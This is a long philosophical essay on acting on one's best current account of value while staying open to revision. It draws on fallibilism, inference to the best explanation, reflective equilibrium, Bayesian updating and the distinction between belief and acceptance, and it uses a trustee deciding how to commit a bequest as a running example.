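# Acting on the best current explanation of value while keeping it open to revision

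## The problem of acting on values that may be mistaken

People who give money away, write laws or choose a career rely on some view of what is worth bringing about. When spelled out, such a view is an account of value. It makes a general claim about what makes things good or bad, and is meant to explain particular judgements. For example, people who hold that only pleasure is good in itself use this claim to explain why health and friendship are worth having. But rival accounts also have able defenders, and earlier generations confidently held views about slavery that hardly anyone would defend now. So a person who acts on the account she finds best has to allow that it may be wrong. Epistemology, decision theory and ethics each address part of the question of how she should act on it given that uncertainty.

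Waiting for certainty about value has no end date, so in practice it amounts to choosing whatever happens when nobody acts. This differs from waiting a month for a test result, which can be sensible. Suppose a hospital committee refuses to decide how to weigh length of life against quality of life until philosophers agree. Meanwhile a bed stays empty, an outcome that every account under discussion ranks near the bottom.

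She could instead pick the best account and act as if it were certain. This lets her get things done, but some of them are permanent. A council that floods a valley for a reservoir cannot get the valley back if it later changes its mind about the value of the landscape. A less visible danger is that someone who regards the question as closed has no reason to listen to a good objection, so even a reversible mistake can last for decades.

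### Fallibilism and suspended judgement

Fallibilism is the view that no belief can ever have conclusive rational support, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* (2005) puts it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce named it in the late nineteenth century. In *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution*, he argued that all reasoning about matters of fact resembles judging a whole collection by a handful drawn from it. Such reasoning cannot give certainty, because the rest of the collection may be quite unlike the handful. It cannot give exactness either, because a finite handful yields only certain ratios. And however many cases have agreed so far, there may be an exception among those nobody has examined.

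Peirce questioned the idea that some principles need no sample because people know them a priori, independently of experience. He asked how anyone knows that such principles are certain. If they know it by reasoning, the doubts about reasoning apply. Otherwise they are taking their own judgement at face value, "without criticism or credentials", which Peirce called barring the gate of inquiry. His argument applies to ethics, where people often defend a principle by calling it self-evident.

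Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, extended the view to moral standards in an addendum that Critical Rationalism's *Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013) summarises. Philosophers had proposed feelings of pleasure and pain, a moral sense, or practical reason as an authority in ethics to match observation in science. Popper held that none of these is an authority and that ethics does not need one. He granted that people have something like an intellectual intuition, a convincing sense of seeing the truth. He thought it was indispensable in a way, but that it often leads people dangerously astray.

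Leite explains in *Fallibilism* that the standard definition calls a justification fallible if someone could have it while the belief was false. This works for a belief about when the bus leaves, but it fails for necessary truths, because they could not have been false and so any justification for believing them would count as infallible. The problem matters more for values than for most subjects, since many philosophers think that the basic truths about value, if there are any, are necessary. One repair is to say that the believer is fallible in the sense that her belief might have failed to be knowledge, for instance because the same way of thinking could have led her to a different, false belief. Leite does not find this kind of repair fully satisfying, but it is enough for practical purposes, since a person choosing between accounts of value is worried about whether her way of choosing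 is reliable.

The possibility that a value is mistaken is not by itself a reason to suspend judgement, because it does not make error likely. Norton, in *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (2025), allows that the falsity of a well-supported claim may be extremely unlikely and still possible, and Rescher (1998), in *Fallibilism*, describes scientific knowledge as provisional but available. Peirce held in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* that a person who really doubts has a positive reason for doubting. A general reminder that humans err is not a reason to doubt one claim more than any other. Popper held that the aim is truth, not certainty, and that people approach truth "chiefly by searching for mistakes" (quoted in Brain Pickings, *In Search of a Better World*, 2017). Someone has to put a claim forward before anyone can find the mistake in it. Leite takes the central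 insight of fallibilism to be that one can reasonably treat an issue as settled for present action and stay open to new arguments about it.

Some philosophers do argue, on other grounds, for suspending judgement about particular questions. Anthony DiGiovanni's argument concerns choices between actions on the basis of all their consequences for everyone. DiGiovanni holds that to prefer one action on that basis, a person must in some sense expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up every consequence, would rank it higher. Our grasp of the consequences, on this view, is too coarse to support any such expectation, so the preference is unjustified. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* replies that a question can be very hard without being hopeless. Calling it hopeless means claiming that nobody could reach a reasonable judgement however carefully they looked, which is a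 bold claim for a humble person to make. The paper also argues that we should be more confident that starting a nuclear war is a bad prospect than that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true.

A commenter imagined someone who weighs the same considerations but judges that nuclear war would be good in the long run, perhaps because the survivors would be more peaceful, and asked why we should trust either judgement over a coin flip. The response was that no neutral procedure settles such questions, just as none settles whether to trust induction, so everyone has to look at the substance and judge. The commenter objected that evolution has weeded out bad judgement about jumping off cliffs, but nothing comparable has trained our judgement about the far future. This seems a fair point about the far future, but it does not revive the case for suspending judgement about everything, and the commenter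 was careful to distinguish the two.

### Sure, committed, locked in

Peirce's position contains a difficulty. He thought that a person has to embrace a proposition without reservation before acting on it, because doubt "can only paralyze action", while a scientist must be ready to throw out any belief the moment experience turns against it. Boyd's *Levi's Challenge and Peirce's Theory/Practice Distinction* discusses the philosopher Isaac Levi's objection to this. Levi separated being certain of something from being closed to revising it. Someone can know enough about coins to give no serious thought to the possibility that one will fly off towards Alpha Centauri when tossed, and could still change their mind about coins tomorrow. Levi rejected the further demand that everyone always treat every logical possibility of error as a serious one.

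Some readers defend Peirce by attributing two standards to him, full assurance in practice and full openness in science. Boyd objects that this makes Peirce a dogmatist in practice and a sceptic in science. Splitting the standards this way would be especially bad for values, because people would stop being open to correction when they act. It is better to distinguish the different things the word "belief" covers.

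*Credence* is degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. *Confidence in a credence* is how sure the agent is of that number, and it depends on how much evidence supports it. Most people would give heads a credence of 0.5 both for a coin that has come up heads in half of ten thousand tosses and for an untested coin from a stranger's pocket. Ten heads in a row should hardly change the credence for the tested coin, but might well change it for the stranger's. Similarly, a student after one lecture and a scholar after thirty years can have the same credence in an account of value, but it would be odd to expect both credences to be equally stable. DiGiovanni thinks that under deep uncertainty any precise number is arbitrary. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* replies that lacking a procedure for finding the right number does not show that there isn't one.

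To *accept* a claim is to use it as a premise when making decisions in a given context, however likely one thinks it is to be true. Peirce's scientist accepts a result when she adds it to the list of premises she proposes to use, without intending to stake anything on it. Christopher Hookway examines Peirce's writing on this in *Belief, Confidence, and the Method of Science* and adds that Peirce sometimes thought it rational to act on a proposition that one only hopes is true.

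*Commitment* is how far an agent's choices depend on a claim and how hard it would be to withdraw from them. In one of Hookway's cases, someone relies on a scientific result to escape mortal danger, and once she is safe, nothing in her life depends on it. In another, a microbiologist puts his life savings into the commercial use of his own discovery. The first person staked more, but only the second is still committed a year later, and he now has an interest in the result being true. Peirce feared that such an interest would spoil a scientist's scrutiny of his own results. Hookway thinks this fear is excessive for science, because colleagues without shares in the company keep testing the result. A family or a charitable board acting on its own account of value may have no disinterested colleagues to test that account.

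*Lock-in* is commitment that persists even if later evidence or argument counts against it. The flooded valley is an example. A couple who have built a house in the wrong town are heavily committed but not locked in, because they can sell at a loss. Lock-in can also be a state of mind. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on moral reflection, mentions people who might fix their values on impulse, just to stop a bewildering process of thinking them over.

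How confident people are in a value does not determine how much they commit to acting on it. A man who is all but certain that needless suffering is bad may give only five pounds a month to relieve it, by a standing order he can cancel at any time. Peirce had a more extreme case. He asked whether a very rich person should stake an entire fortune against one cent on twice two being four, and said no, since the person might be hypnotised or briefly insane, and anyone who kept making such bets would eventually lose one. In the reservoir case, if each council member who voted in favour had a credence of only about 0.55 that cheap power mattered more than the valley, the water would be just as deep as if they had been sure. Peirce observed that a belief does not make anyone act at once, but disposes a person to behave in a certain way when the occasion arises. The person must still decide how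 much to stake and for how long.

### What can be open or closed

A person can be open to revision about one thing and closed about another. Besides an account of value, she has a *world-model*, which is the set of hypotheses she considers about how things are and her credence in each. She also has a *method of inference*, which is how she draws conclusions from evidence and argument.

A foundation might review the evidence on malaria nets every spring and move its money accordingly, but never ask whether deaths averted is the right thing to count. Its model of the world is open to revision, but its account of value is not. A donor might have the opposite problem: he reads moral philosophy and changes his mind about what matters twice a year, but refuses to consider evidence that his favourite programme does not work.

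A closed method is harder to notice, because a person who has one may still change her mind quite often. Peirce considered several ways of settling belief, including tenacity (clinging to what one already thinks) and authority. Someone who takes her values from an authority will revise them whenever the authority does, but she cannot discover that the authority is wrong, because she accepts nothing else as a reason. A closed method therefore limits how far the other two can improve.

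A person's account of value and their model of the world also affect each other. *Value uncertainty*, an essay classifying the ways people can be unsure of what they value, gives two examples. Betty doesn't care about the welfare of octopuses, but would if she knew more about their nervous systems and behaviour. Cameron cares about his future self, but has to rethink this if he comes to doubt that people keep one identity over time, because a category he used to define his values may not fit the world. Someone who is willing to revise their account of value but never learns more about the things it covers may be less open to revision than they think.

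### What a mistake about value would be

Calling an account of value mistaken seems to presuppose that there is something for it to be mistaken about. Moral realists think there is, because they hold that moral sentences sometimes state facts that do not depend on anyone's judgement. On this view, an account of value can be wrong in the same way as an estimate of the distance to the moon. Everyone might share the error, and no amount of honest reflection guarantees that anyone will find it.

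Anti-realists deny this, and *Value uncertainty*, following the philosopher Richard Joyce, sorts them into three groups. Noncognitivists think moral sentences express something like emotion and are neither true nor false. Error theorists think moral sentences are meant to state facts but are never true. Subjectivists think moral truths exist but depend on someone's judgement. For a subjectivist, a person's account of value is mistaken if it differs from what she would endorse on reflection, or, as *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole* puts it, from what she would value if she were "perfectly wise and informed". So an anti-realist can see a past change of mind as an improvement and expect to make further improvements.

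This standard may not give a single answer. The essay points out that the order in which a person meets the arguments, or the company she keeps while thinking, could lead her to quite different convictions. Her values would then be under-defined, and she would have to settle them partly by choice. That leaves less room for error, but an account of value that she would reject however her reflection went would still be a mistake by her own standard. It is less clear what being mistaken about value would mean for noncognitivists and error theorists. But they too could be wrong about the nature of morality, and if there are moral facts, a person who denied them has missed something important.

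Popper's position suggests that people can expose their values to criticism without first settling the dispute between realists and anti-realists about value. He allowed that adopting a standard may be said to create it, as when a country adopts traffic rules, whereas adopting a hypothesis does not create a fact. But he held that standards are still open to rational discussion, and that asking whether something meets a standard is very different from asking whether we like it. So a realist can treat credence in an account of value as credence that it is true, while an anti-realist can treat it as credence that she would endorse the account after reflection.

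### The trustee

Suppose that a donor has died and left money with a trustee, with instructions to do good with it but no indication of what good is. The trustee has credence 0.6 in account A of what the money should promote, 0.3 in account B, and 0.1 in the *catch-all*, the hypothesis that no explanation formulated so far is right. A might be that the money should relieve suffering and B that it should extend knowledge, but any two accounts that thoughtful people disagree about would do. A is her best current explanation because it explains the judgements and evidence available to her better than any rival formulated so far.

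She can spend the money on A through yearly grants, which she can stop or redirect whenever she likes, or she can hand over the whole capital as a permanent endowment, under a deed that restricts it to A's purposes for ever. With an endowment, the recipients could plan decades ahead and offer people permanent posts, and no careless successor could divert the money. Yearly grants would let her act on what she learns, but nobody can build an institution with only one year's income promised.

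Suppose a donor has a credence of 0.6 in A, one of two rival views about what is valuable, and accepts A as a premise when deciding where to give. She can write a cheque each year or sign a deed that permanently commits her money to serving A. Her credence and her acceptance of A are the same in either case. Her confidence in the 0.6 is a separate matter, since that figure might rest on an afternoon's reading or on ten years of argument. The yearly grants commit her only lightly, because she can redirect later ones. The deed creates lock-in, because the money would keep serving A even if someone showed her next spring that the rival view, B, was right. She could also leave everything in the bank, where for the time being it would serve neither view.

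## How a best explanation of value is reached and what confidence it earns

The trustee can arrive at her credence of 0.6 in account A by asking which account makes the most sense of the judgements about value that she finds hard to give up. She can't base it on how often accounts like A have turned out true, because nobody has such a record. Concluding that a hypothesis is true or acceptable because it explains the evidence best is called inference to the best explanation, or abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of someone who finds crumbs, a dirty plate and an empty milk carton on the kitchen table and concludes that a housemate had a midnight snack. A burglar might have stopped to eat, but that explanation is more contrived.

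### From data to verdict

The discovery of Neptune shows the steps. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory of gravitation, assuming there were only seven planets. This was the datum. The candidate explanations were that Newton's theory was false and that an eighth planet was pulling Uranus off course. Astronomers could compare these on *scope* (how much of the evidence a candidate explains), *simplicity* (how few separate assumptions it needs) and *fit* (how well it agrees with what people already have good reason to believe). Rejecting Newton's theory fitted badly with its long run of successes, while an eighth planet needed only one new assumption. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently ranked the planet first and inferred that it existed, and astronomers soon found it.

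These criteria have no units of measurement, and a candidate with wider scope is often less simple, so two careful people can rank the same candidates differently. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, people sometimes greatly overrated the probability of the simpler explanation. Elliott (2021) points out in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism* that the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if true need not be the one that does best on prior plausibility, simplicity and scope, and argues that inference to the best explanation cannot favour both.

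People who agree on how to rank the explanations still have to decide what to conclude from the ranking. A hypothesis can explain the data better than every rival on a short list and still be improbable, so ranking first does not establish that it is true, although textbooks often tell the reader to infer that it is. Gilbert Harman, who named the inference in 1965, wrote that one must first "be able to reject all such alternative hypotheses", in a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*. The philosophers Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton require the best candidate to also be good enough, though there is no agreed test for "good enough". Theo Kuipers draws only the comparative conclusion that the top candidate is closer to the truth than the others.

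On any of these versions, new information can overturn the conclusion. Someone who sees two estranged friends jogging together may reasonably conclude that they have made up. If she then learns that they used to be business partners and still have financial matters to settle, that conclusion no longer follows, although everything she knew before is still true.

### Judgements as data

In ethics the data are judgements about what is good or bad, right or wrong, and the candidate explanations are principles that would explain them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls described a way of bringing the two together and called the result reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a person begins with her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain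 from the answer. Rawls also let her discard judgements she holds hesitantly. Joseph Raz objected that although a hesitant judgement may well be rejected later, that is no reason to exclude it from the start. For example, a man with extremist views may be only weakly inclined to believe in equality, and discarding that judgement would remove the one that could correct his views.

She then looks for principles that explain her judgements and extend to cases she has not considered. When a principle and a judgement clash, she has to revise or abandon one of them. Edward (2023) writes in *Reflective equilibrium in political philosophy and its critics* that a theory must change if it conflicts with most of the judgements, but that if it entails most of them and conflicts with only a few, one may give up those few. Rawls treated even firm convictions, such as the injustice of religious intolerance,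 as only provisionally fixed. Astronomers also throw out odd readings, but they can inspect the telescope, and it is harder to say how one would inspect a moral judgement.

If she only makes her initial judgements more consistent, she reaches what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium. A wide one requires her to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Norman Daniels, who developed the method after Rawls, added that these background theories need some support independent of the judgements the principle is meant to explain. Otherwise she counts the same judgements twice and becomes more confident without having learnt anything.

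Richard Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think that the strength of a person's initial beliefs matches their credibility. A set of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still be fiction. Defenders reply that someone who has considered the alternatives and removed the contradictions typically has a more credible view than someone who has not. That seems right, but it is another comparative claim, and a view can become more credible while remaining doubtful. People who start from different judgements may also reach different equilibria. In that case, T. M. Scanlon advises finding the point where their reasoning diverged and asking who made the better decision there.

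### The deceived man

Suppose the trustee wants to know what makes a life go well for the person living it. She starts with four judgements:

- Chronic pain makes a life worse.
- An absorbing job is better than a dull one at the same pay.
- Friendship is usually good for both friends.
- Keeping a man breathing in a coma from which he will never wake does him no good.

One principle explains all four: how well a life goes depends only on how it feels from the inside. Pain feels bad, absorbing work and friendship feel good, and a permanent coma does not feel like anything. We can call this the experience account.

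Then she thinks of a man whose wife and friends despise him but never let it show. He dies happy at eighty. She judges that his life went worse than it would have with real friends. The experience account implies that it went exactly as well, because the two lives would have felt the same.

She could give up this judgement. It is hard to picture the man without picturing the day he finds out, so she may be responding to that scene, even though the story rules it out. Or she could revise the principle so that pleasant feelings count only when they do not rest on a false belief. But a small child's delight in Father Christmas seems good for the child, and a clause added for one case is the standard example of an ad hoc element.

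Her other option is to look for a better account. On the desire account, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he wants. The deceived man wanted friends who liked him and did not have them, so this account explains the judgement. But Derek Parfit describes a case that is awkward for it. A traveller meets an ill stranger and hopes she will recover. She does, but the traveller never hears of her again. In its simple form, the desire account implies that her recovery made the traveller's life go better, which is hard to believe.

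One alternative is a list account, which counts pleasure, friendship and knowledge as separate goods. It fits nearly all the trustee's judgements, but partly because she can add an item whenever a judgement doesn't fit. Another is a mixed account, on which what is good for people is enjoying things worth enjoying, but she would then have to explain what makes them worth enjoying. She might reasonably still put the experience account first, because it is the simplest and she has some reason to distrust the one judgement against it. But that reason doesn't refute the judgement, so she should be less confident in the account than she was before she thought of the deceived man.

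### Do moral facts explain anything?

The experience account is meant to explain why certain lives go well, but the fact that a life goes well may not explain why anyone judges that it does. This matters because in science an observation often supports a hypothesis by being an effect of what the hypothesis describes.

Harman pressed the point in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has gone past. The best explanation of why she thinks so includes the proton. Someone else turns a corner, sees youths setting fire to a cat, and thinks that this is wrong. Harman argued that what the youths did and the onlooker's psychology and upbringing are enough to explain this thought, and that adding that the act really was wrong explains nothing more. If he is right, the judgement is evidence about the onlooker, and it is unclear how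 it could be evidence about wrongness.

In *Moral Explanations* (1985), Nicholas Sturgeon replied by suggesting that we can test whether something is relevant to an explanation by asking what would have happened without it. For the act not to have been wrong, it would have had to lack the gratuitous cruelty, and then the onlooker probably would not have condemned it. So its wrongness seems relevant to his judgement. Sturgeon added that people explain events by moral facts all the time. One of his examples was the idea that a strong movement against slavery arose when it did partly because slavery in the New World was worse than earlier forms.

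Harman was not persuaded. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can say that the cruelty explains everything the wrongness is supposed to explain, and that Sturgeon's test assumes that cruelty is wrong. Sturgeon replied that the physicist is in the same position, because she relies on physics to say what the chamber would have looked like without a proton. This is a good reply for someone who already accepts some moral claims and wants to know whether they can support others, but it gives a complete sceptic no reason to accept any. The trustee already accepts some, but she can't test them as the physicist can. A physicist can remove the source of the protons and see whether the trails stop, but nobody can remove the wrongness from an act of cruelty, leave everything else as it was, and see whether people stop objecting.

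Harman's challenge has much less force against an anti-realist who treats her confidence in an account of value as confidence that she would endorse it after reflection, because her present judgements are evidence of what she would endorse.

### Where the judgements come from

Evolutionary debunking arguments challenge the data more directly. Sharon Street gave a general version in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). People who cared for their children and returned favours left more descendants, so natural selection favoured them, and it would have done so whether or not these things were really good. If facts about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for selection to have pushed people towards true beliefs about value. Street concluded that realism about value is mistaken, but a realist who accepts the rest of her reasoning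 has to conclude that the data are unreliable.

David Enoch replies that no coincidence is needed. He argues that selection favoured whatever helped people survive and reproduce, and that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection therefore pushed people towards roughly true beliefs about value, even though their truth played no part in the process. Critics object that Enoch assumes survival is good, which is the kind of belief under suspicion. The objection is fair, but it is hard to see how anyone could check a whole class of judgements without relying on some of them.

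Peter Singer makes a narrower argument against Rawls's method. Many people think it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that will kill several others, but acceptable to throw a switch that diverts the trolley so that it kills one person. Brain scans showed more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. Singer suggests that hands-on violence provokes an inherited emotional response because it was possible throughout human evolution, while switches are too recent to provoke one. He thinks this difference has no moral significance, and concludes that Rawls's method is wrong to give such judgements a central role.

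According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on reflective equilibrium, Folke Tersman replies that the wide version of the method can incorporate Singer's theory. A person who finds the theory convincing adds it to her background theories and gives the footbridge judgement less weight. Singer's argument also relies on a moral judgement of his own, that it does not matter how recently a way of killing became possible, so he cannot be discrediting all such judgements.

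Experiments on philosophers give more specific grounds for caution than evolutionary history does. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral cases affected professional philosophers' answers, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. A philosopher whose answer depends on which case came first is responding to something she herself would call irrelevant.

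A successful debunking argument shows that a person would have made a judgement whether or not it was true, so the judgement should not move her credence in either direction. The trustee might suspect that people recoil from being despised by their companions, even in a story where it does no harm, because it was so dangerous for early humans. That would weaken the evidence against the experience account. But aversion to pain has an evolutionary history too, so she cannot apply the argument to this judgement and ignore it for others.

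### The best of a bad lot

Even with perfect data, the true explanation may not be among those considered. After his success with Neptune, Leverrier tried in 1859 to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, by inferring a small planet near the sun, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades without success. The right explanation was general relativity, which nobody had thought of yet when Leverrier made his inference.

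Bas van Fraassen made the general argument in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Believing the best available explanation is a reliable rule only if the truth is usually among the available explanations. People hardly ever consider all possible explanations, and there is no obvious reason to think they are especially good at finding the true one. So by following the rule, they may well end up believing "the best of a bad lot".

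One of Lipton's replies was to complete the list. If the candidates are A and B, adding "neither A nor B" ensures that one of the hypotheses is true. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on abduction notes that the added hypothesis makes no definite predictions and so explains hardly anything. It will come last even when it is true, so completing the list doesn't guarantee that the true hypothesis will look best.

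Lipton also replied, in *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993), that van Fraassen's position is unstable. Van Fraassen allows, at least for the sake of argument, that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have. But they rank theories using background theories, and could hardly do it well if those were badly wrong. The background theories were once the best explanations available. So if scientists rank reliably, their best explanations must often have been close to the truth. This argument has some force in physics, where successful predictions give reason to think the ranking is reliable. It is much weaker for accounts of value, which have no comparable record of success.

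More recent work mostly accepts that the rule needs changing. Finnur Dellsén argued in 2017 that the best-known attempts to dismiss the objection as confused fail. On his view, explanatory reasoning is a guide to how probable the available hypotheses are relative to one another, and van Fraassen's argument does not apply to this more modest use. He has also proposed that the best explanation so far can become good enough through a process he calls explanatory consolidation. As evidence accumulates and people try and fail to formulate something better, it becomes more plausible that the leading explanation is better than any that could be formulated.

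Dellsén proposes that how confident we should be in the best available explanation depends partly on how long and how hard people have looked for alternatives. Philosophers have criticized the experience account and its rivals for many centuries, so the trustee's candidates have had far more scrutiny than a new theory would have. But much of that work has produced new variants instead of eliminating old ones, which makes it hard to believe that the list of candidates is complete.

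### Explanation and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard method for changing credences in light of evidence. The new credence in a hypothesis is its old credence multiplied by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, divided by the sum of these products for all the hypotheses. The division makes the new credences add up to 1.

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time and another that does so 40 per cent of the time. A woman takes one out at random and tosses it, and it lands heads. Multiplying the probability that she picked each coin by its chance of landing heads gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the first coin and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for the second. Her new credence that she has the first coin is therefore 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60.

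This procedure does not refer to explanation. Someone who thinks explanatory success deserves extra credit could add a bonus to the best explanation before dividing. With a bonus of 0.05, her credence becomes 0.35 / 0.55, or about 0.64.

Van Fraassen argued that any such rule is either redundant, because it agrees with Bayes' rule, or incoherent, because it exposes its user to a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. In the coin example, before the toss, the woman sells an opponent a ticket that pays £100 if she has the heads-heavy coin. She charges £60, which she thinks is fair, and the sale is cancelled if the toss lands tails. She also bets £1.82 at even odds that the toss will land heads, which is fair too. If it lands heads, the bonus raises her price for the ticket, and she buys it back for £63.64. She loses £3.64 on the ticket and wins £1.82 on the side bet. If it lands tails,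 the ticket sale is cancelled and she loses the side bet. Either way she is £1.82 worse off, and she could have worked this out in advance.

Igor Douven, a philosopher who has long defended explanatory rules, does not think this settles the matter. In *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning* (2020), he compares the predictable loss of money to the cost of eating in a restaurant, which may still be worth it. The bonus must bring enough benefit to make up for the risk.

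Douven simulated a coin whose chance of heads could be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. He compared two rules, both starting with equal credence in all eleven hypotheses about that chance. One was Bayes' rule. The other added a bonus of 0.05 after each toss to the hypothesis closest to the proportion of heads so far, splitting the bonus if two were equally close. For each possible chance of heads, he ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses and recorded when each rule first gave the true hypothesis a credence above 0.9.

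The bonus rule was usually faster. Its most common crossing point was around the hundredth toss whatever the bias, while for Bayes' rule it was mostly well after that. The difference was statistically significant for every bias he tested from 0.1 to 0.5, except 0.1 itself. The results were the same when he counted only crossings after which the credence stayed above 0.9.

The bonus can also go to the wrong hypothesis. If a fair coin is tossed ten times, the chance of exactly five heads is only about 0.25, so the bonus after the tenth toss goes to a false hypothesis about three times in four. Douven measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each credence and the hypothesis's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). The bonus rule did slightly worse on average for most biases, but the differences were not statistically significant. He declines to call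 this a victory. In his view, the right balance of speed and accuracy depends on the situation, and an explanatory rule has the advantage that people can adjust the size of the bonus. An earlier comparison, *Inference to the Best Explanation versus Bayes's Rule in a Social Setting* (2017), found that explanatory updating outperformed Bayes' rule when simulated agents also considered one another's credences.

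Defenders of Bayes' rule also argue that a person who uses her present credences to predict her accuracy after the next piece of evidence will expect to do best by following that rule. Douven objects that she wants actual accuracy, not expected accuracy judged by credences she is about to revise. But nobody can choose a rule by its actual accuracy without already knowing which hypothesis is true. Speed in reaching the truth is also a doubtful reason, by itself, to prefer a rule, since a rule that produces hasty conclusions will reach the truth early whenever those conclusions happen to be right.

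In any case, Douven's simulations give little support to giving an account of value a bonus. The coin's true bias was always among his eleven hypotheses, so the bad-lot problem could not arise. He also had up to 500 independent tosses, whereas the trustee gets no new evidence when she thinks about the deceived man for the fiftieth time. If she gave her favourite account a bonus each time, she would become nearly certain for no reason.

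Lipton suggested letting explanatory considerations guide the numbers that go into Bayes' rule, without adding a separate bonus for explanation. A simple account that fits well with background knowledge might get a higher starting credence, and an account that explains a judgement well makes that judgement more probable. The numbers will be rough, but the trustee will count each consideration only once.

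### What the ranking licenses

Suppose the trustee does this for the four accounts of what makes a life go well, counting the deceived man against the experience account but not very heavily. Her credences are then 0.4 in the experience account, 0.25 in the desire account, 0.2 in the list account and 0.15 in the mixed account. The experience account is her best current explanation, 1.6 times as probable as its nearest rival, the desire account. If she learnt that one of those two was true, her credence in the experience account should rise to about 0.62.

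She should also think the leading account is probably false, since the other three have a combined credence of 0.6. Her four credences add up to 1, which leaves none for an account nobody has formulated. If she reserved 0.1 for that possibility and reduced the four proportionally, her credence in the leading account would drop to 0.36.

So she should be careful about what she infers from the experience account ranking first. It implies that the deceived man lost nothing by being deceived. The other three accounts imply that he did lose something, whether because he didn't get what he wanted, because he had no real friends, or because what he enjoyed was a sham. By her own figures, she should therefore have a credence of 0.6 that his life went worse, even though her best explanation implies that it didn't. The ranking also depends on how finely she divides the candidates. If she had listed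 the three rivals as a single hypothesis, that something besides experience matters, it would have ranked first.

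## Using a claim as a premise without believing it more firmly

An account of value can rank first and still be more likely false than true, but the trustee still has to send out this year's grants. If she writes her guidelines as though account A were correct, she accepts A. She learns nothing about A by doing so, so her credence should stay at 0.6. Several philosophers hold that acceptance differs from belief, though they disagree about what acceptance is. Others think that an agent with credences has no use for acceptance.

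### From the jury room to the building site

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguishes belief, a passive disposition to feel that a claim is true when one considers it, from acceptance, an active policy of reasoning from the claim whether or not it feels true. Suppose a juror has read in a newspaper that the defendant confessed, but the judge has excluded the confession. She can't stop feeling that he did it, but she can still reason only from the evidence the court allows and vote to acquit. The rules and purpose of the trial determine what she accepts, and she can stop accepting it when the trial ends.

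Cohen also thought that accepting a claim commits people to its consequences, whereas people often fail to believe what follows from their beliefs. This is awkward for anyone who accepts a leading account of value. If the trustee accepts the experience account, she has to accept that the deceived man lost nothing, although she thinks he probably lost something. She needs a way to limit where the premise applies.

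In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), the American philosopher Michael Bratman holds that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another where it is just as relevant. One of his cases concerns a man deciding whether to do a building project all at once or in two stages. Doing it all at once makes sense only if he can already afford the whole thing, but each of his several subcontractors will give him only a range of possible costs. So he assumes that every job will cost the top of its range and plans on the total. If someone then invites him to bet on the real total, with the prize going to the closest guess, he names a lower figure.

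The builder didn't believe in either conversation that every job would come in at its maximum. He accepts it while planning because running out of money halfway would be much worse than having some left over, and the bet has no such asymmetry. Bratman thinks beliefs should depend on evidence and stay the same across contexts. Acceptance also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, the need to keep a problem simple, and the need to work with other people. The builder can drop his assumption as soon as the subcontractors quote fixed prices.

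Some philosophers have argued that people can have moral reasons to believe something against the evidence. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, suggests that such reasons bear on what people should accept, so nobody has to believe against the evidence. Lennertz (2022) extends acceptance to probabilities. Someone whose evidence is too vague to support an exact credence can still accept a probability of, say, 0.6 and plan on it. This would help the trustee if DiGiovanni is right that precise numbers are arbitrary under deep uncertainty.

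As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains, Bas van Fraassen thinks the only belief involved in accepting a scientific theory is that it is empirically adequate, meaning roughly that what it implies about observable things is true. A physicist who accepts a theory of electrons believes what it implies about tracks and meter readings, but she can stay agnostic about electrons while she designs experiments and gives explanations in the theory's terms. Her acceptance also includes a commitment to work with the theory. She checks the belief against observation, but the commitment depends on how useful the theory is, so she can abandon it for a more useful one without deciding that it was false.

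Someone could take a similar attitude to an account of value, believing that it fits people's judgements about cases while remaining agnostic about whether it explains them. But van Fraassen's critics, among them Paul Horwich, have asked what believing a theory would add if the physicist already uses it to predict, explain and argue wherever a believer would. This objection is weaker against Bratman, because his builder bets on a lower figure than a believer would.

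### Are credences and utilities enough?

Richard Jeffrey, one of the founders of modern Bayesian decision theory, thought acceptance was unnecessary. In that theory, an agent has a credence in each possible state of the world and assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. For each option, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her credence in the state that would produce it, and adds up the products. She then picks the option with the highest total, without having to accept anything. *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003) reports Jeffrey's view that scientists should supply society with probabilities and endorse no theory. A glue might be safe enough for toys but not for aircraft, so a chemist who announces that she "accepts" that it is strong enough has made a decision that belongs to the people who will use it.

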